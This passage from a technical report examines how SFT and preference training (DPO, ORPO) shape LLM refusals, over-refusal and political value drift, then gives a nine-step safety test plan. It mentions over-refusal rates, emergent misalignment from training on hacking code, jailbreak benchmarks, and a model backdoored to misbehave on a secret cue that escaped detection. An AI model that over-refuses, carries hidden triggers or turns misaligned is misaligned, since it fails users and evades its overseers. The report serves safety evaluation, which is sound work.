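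LoRA delayed the loss of safety behaviour. The released Llama model gave unsafe answers to 2.4% of harmful requests after LoRA training on 100 examples and to 44.8% after 5,000. A short pilot with LoRA could therefore miss a problem that appears in the full run.

### Which stage sets the behaviour

These experiments change models that already refuse. Other studies have traced where such behaviour comes from, and most of them point to SFT. For *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran only SFT on the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the production models, which had gone through further training. Scores were very similar on tests of unsafe answers, over-refusal, ethical dilemmas and cheating on programming tasks. The team warns against assuming that other model families behave the same way.

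*Value Drifts* found something similar for opinions. It tested Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models during training on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. SFT on WildChat raised the probability that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model would answer neutrally about immigration by 0.38, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. SFT on Alpaca moved the same model towards support. About two thirds of the relevant Alpaca examples took a supportive position, which could also encourage a model to agree too readily.

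Preference training on UltraFeedback then changed little. Under DPO, no probability on the three topics in the paper's main comparison moved by more than 0.13, though SimPO, a related method without a reference model, moved one by 0.27. The changes were small because the chosen and rejected responses in each pair usually took the same position and differed in style. When the researchers built pairs with opposite positions, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53 in a model that already leaned towards support. When the chosen responses opposed immigration, DPO moved the model only partway towards opposition.

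Preference training can thus change a behaviour if the two responses in each pair differ in that behaviour. For refusals, this means pairing a refusal with a compliant answer. This is consistent with the earlier result that DPO on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how well later training can undo what SFT taught. They trained models on survey questions that two demographic groups answered differently, and varied one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. They used SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, GRPO or both. After training, the models generally favoured the majority group more strongly than the data did.

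A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture removed a preference from every starting model. DPO on a balanced mixture changed the models little, and it removed a strong preference only when a clear majority of the answers opposed that preference. A preference stage is therefore an unreliable way to repair unsafe habits from SFT. But the survey answers were single option numbers, so the result may not apply exactly to long refusals.

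For a single-stage run, these studies suggest putting good refusals in the SFT data as well as in the preference pairs. They don't show that deleting the bad examples is enough. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, from the same Google DeepMind interpretability team, reports that removing SFT examples with an unwanted property often works surprisingly poorly. A team can tell whether a filter worked only by testing the finished model.

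### Evidence from combined losses

Most of the evidence so far comes from fine-tuning models that are already aligned, or from training in successive stages. It shows that refusals are fragile, but it can't show whether SFT and preference training damage them when the two run together from the start. Kolář's Emergent Alignment (June 2026) comes closer to this setting because it adds a lightly weighted DPO loss to every SFT update.

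Kolář started from emergent misalignment, a known problem in which training a model to write hacking code can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. During training, the model checked whether its own answers were ethical. An answer that failed became the rejected response in a DPO pair, and an ethical alternative became the chosen one. A larger model then scored the trained model's answers to 24 ordinary questions for alignment, on a scale up to 100.

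Over five runs with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average score was 91 with the DPO term and 85 without it. Accuracy on the coding task was almost identical, and training took about 3% longer. Attempts to steer the model with SFT alone, which uses no rejected answers, failed. A small preference term can therefore help with little effect on the main task, perhaps because the two objectives barely compete.

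The problem was mild to begin with, though. Kolář notes that the judge often gave scores of 85 or 90 to answers that it disagreed with but that were not misaligned by human standards. The experiment did not test refusals or measure gradients, and it started from an instruction-tuned model.

ORPO allows a more direct test because it can start from a base model. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models with SFT or ORPO. WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests, StrongREJECT combines harmful requests with several kinds of attack, and XSTest measures over-refusal. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

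| Model | Method | WildJailbreak attacks | StrongREJECT attacks | XSTest over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | SFT | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

ORPO scored better on all three tests with every model, so adding a preference term improved safety here without increasing over-refusal. Still, the ORPO models refused about a third of harmless prompts, which is far too many for a general assistant.

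The SFT and ORPO training data differ considerably, although the paper describes them as matched. SFT used 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 safety examples, while ORPO used 11,179 pairs, apparently all from the safety dataset. ORPO's advantage could come from this concentration on safety as well as from its loss. The study also has no model trained with SFT and then DPO, so it doesn't show whether one stage is safer than two.

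Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) compared ORPO with DPO in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. They started with a LLaMA-7B model fine-tuned on general instructions, then trained copies of it on a mixture of general and safety preferences. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model wrongly answered at a low sampling temperature.

| Test data | SFT only | ORPO after SFT | DPO after SFT |
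|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (same source as training) | 17.4 | 7.4 | 1.9 |
| BeaverTails | 57.9 | 39.0 | 12.6 |
| DataAdvisor | 91.4 | 50.1 | 2.6 |

ORPO was 5.5 points worse than DPO on familiar data and 47.5 points worse on DataAdvisor. Models trained with either method refused about 2% or less of ordinary requests, but these were neutral prompts, not the borderline ones where over-refusal usually appears.

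Janiak and colleagues suggest that the SFT term in ORPO's loss may explain its weak generalisation. This would fit Gorbatovski and colleagues' finding that ORPO works better without this term after an SFT stage. Janiak and colleagues also used different learning rates for the methods and didn't compare several values of ORPO's preference weight. Because ORPO started from an SFT model, they compared two second stages, so their results raise concerns about the ORPO loss more than about single-stage training.

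The two ORPO studies are compatible, since both found ORPO safer than SFT alone. Neither these studies nor any others found in searches compared the safety of true single-stage and two-stage runs on the same data with equal tuning, so teams will have to make that comparison themselves.

### A test plan

General benchmarks cannot replace direct safety tests. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) reports MMLU scores of 46.90% for a Llama-2 model, 46.88% after DPO and 46.89% after ORPO. These nearly identical scores suggest that the model kept its knowledge, but they don't measure refusals. The following plan tests safety directly.

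1. **Build separate test sets before training.** Use at least one set each for plainly harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and honesty. The honesty set should include questions the model can't answer and users who state something false. About 400 prompts per set is a reasonable start. If one model refuses 90% of harmful requests and another 85%, the standard error of the difference is then about 2.3 points, so smaller changes need more prompts.

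2. **Score what the model writes.** Let it answer freely, several times per prompt, at the sampling settings that users will get. Record full refusals, partial refusals and full answers separately. If another model does the scoring, have people check a sample from every set, including some answers the judge marked as safe.

3. **Train matched baselines.** Besides the single-objective runs used to test for negative transfer, train a two-stage model on the same data with equal tuning. A further joint run without the safety examples shows how much of the model's safety comes from them.

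4. **Repeat each design with at least three seeds and report every result.** *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) lists two DPO runs of a 3-billion-parameter model that differed only in their seed and scored 16.5% and 12.4% on maths problems. Safety scores could vary as much. A claim that safety has *not* declined needs more seeds than a claim that it has, and a good average shouldn't excuse one unsafe run.

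5. **Test during training, starting early.** Guo and colleagues saw refusals collapse within 25 updates, so a first check after 1,000 could come too late. A hundred harmful and a hundred borderline prompts are enough to catch a large change. At the same checkpoints, measure the cosine between the SFT gradient and the gradient of a fixed batch of refusals. A steadily negative value is a reason to search the SFT data for harmful answers, but a value near zero is no proof of safety.

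6. **Judge refusals and over-refusal together.** Plot the two rates against each other for every checkpoint and weight. More safety data can suddenly make over-refusal worse. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), most models' refusals on an over-refusal benchmark stayed fairly stable as the number of safety pairs grew. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, they rose sharply after about 2,000 pairs and passed 20% near 4,000.

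7. **Include scenarios unlike the training data.** Use harmful requests from other sources, other languages, role-play, long conversations and tasks with tools. Janiak and colleagues' results show why, since a modest gap on familiar prompts became an enormous one on unfamiliar prompts. Hidden triggers are harder to test for. Kolář's method did not detect the problem in a model trained to misbehave on a secret cue until the cue appeared.

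8. **Test what happens after release.** If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, train copies of both designs on 100 and on 5,000 harmless examples, then repeat the safety tests. Two models that refuse equally well at first may not be equally durable.

9. **Set limits in advance for each behaviour.** For example, a team might reject a single-stage model that is more than two points worse than the two-stage baseline on any safety set, whatever its average. If a model fails, first add or upweight examples of the behaviour it lost. A few dozen refusals may be enough, but the whole set of tests has to be run again afterwards, because the repair can cause over-refusal.
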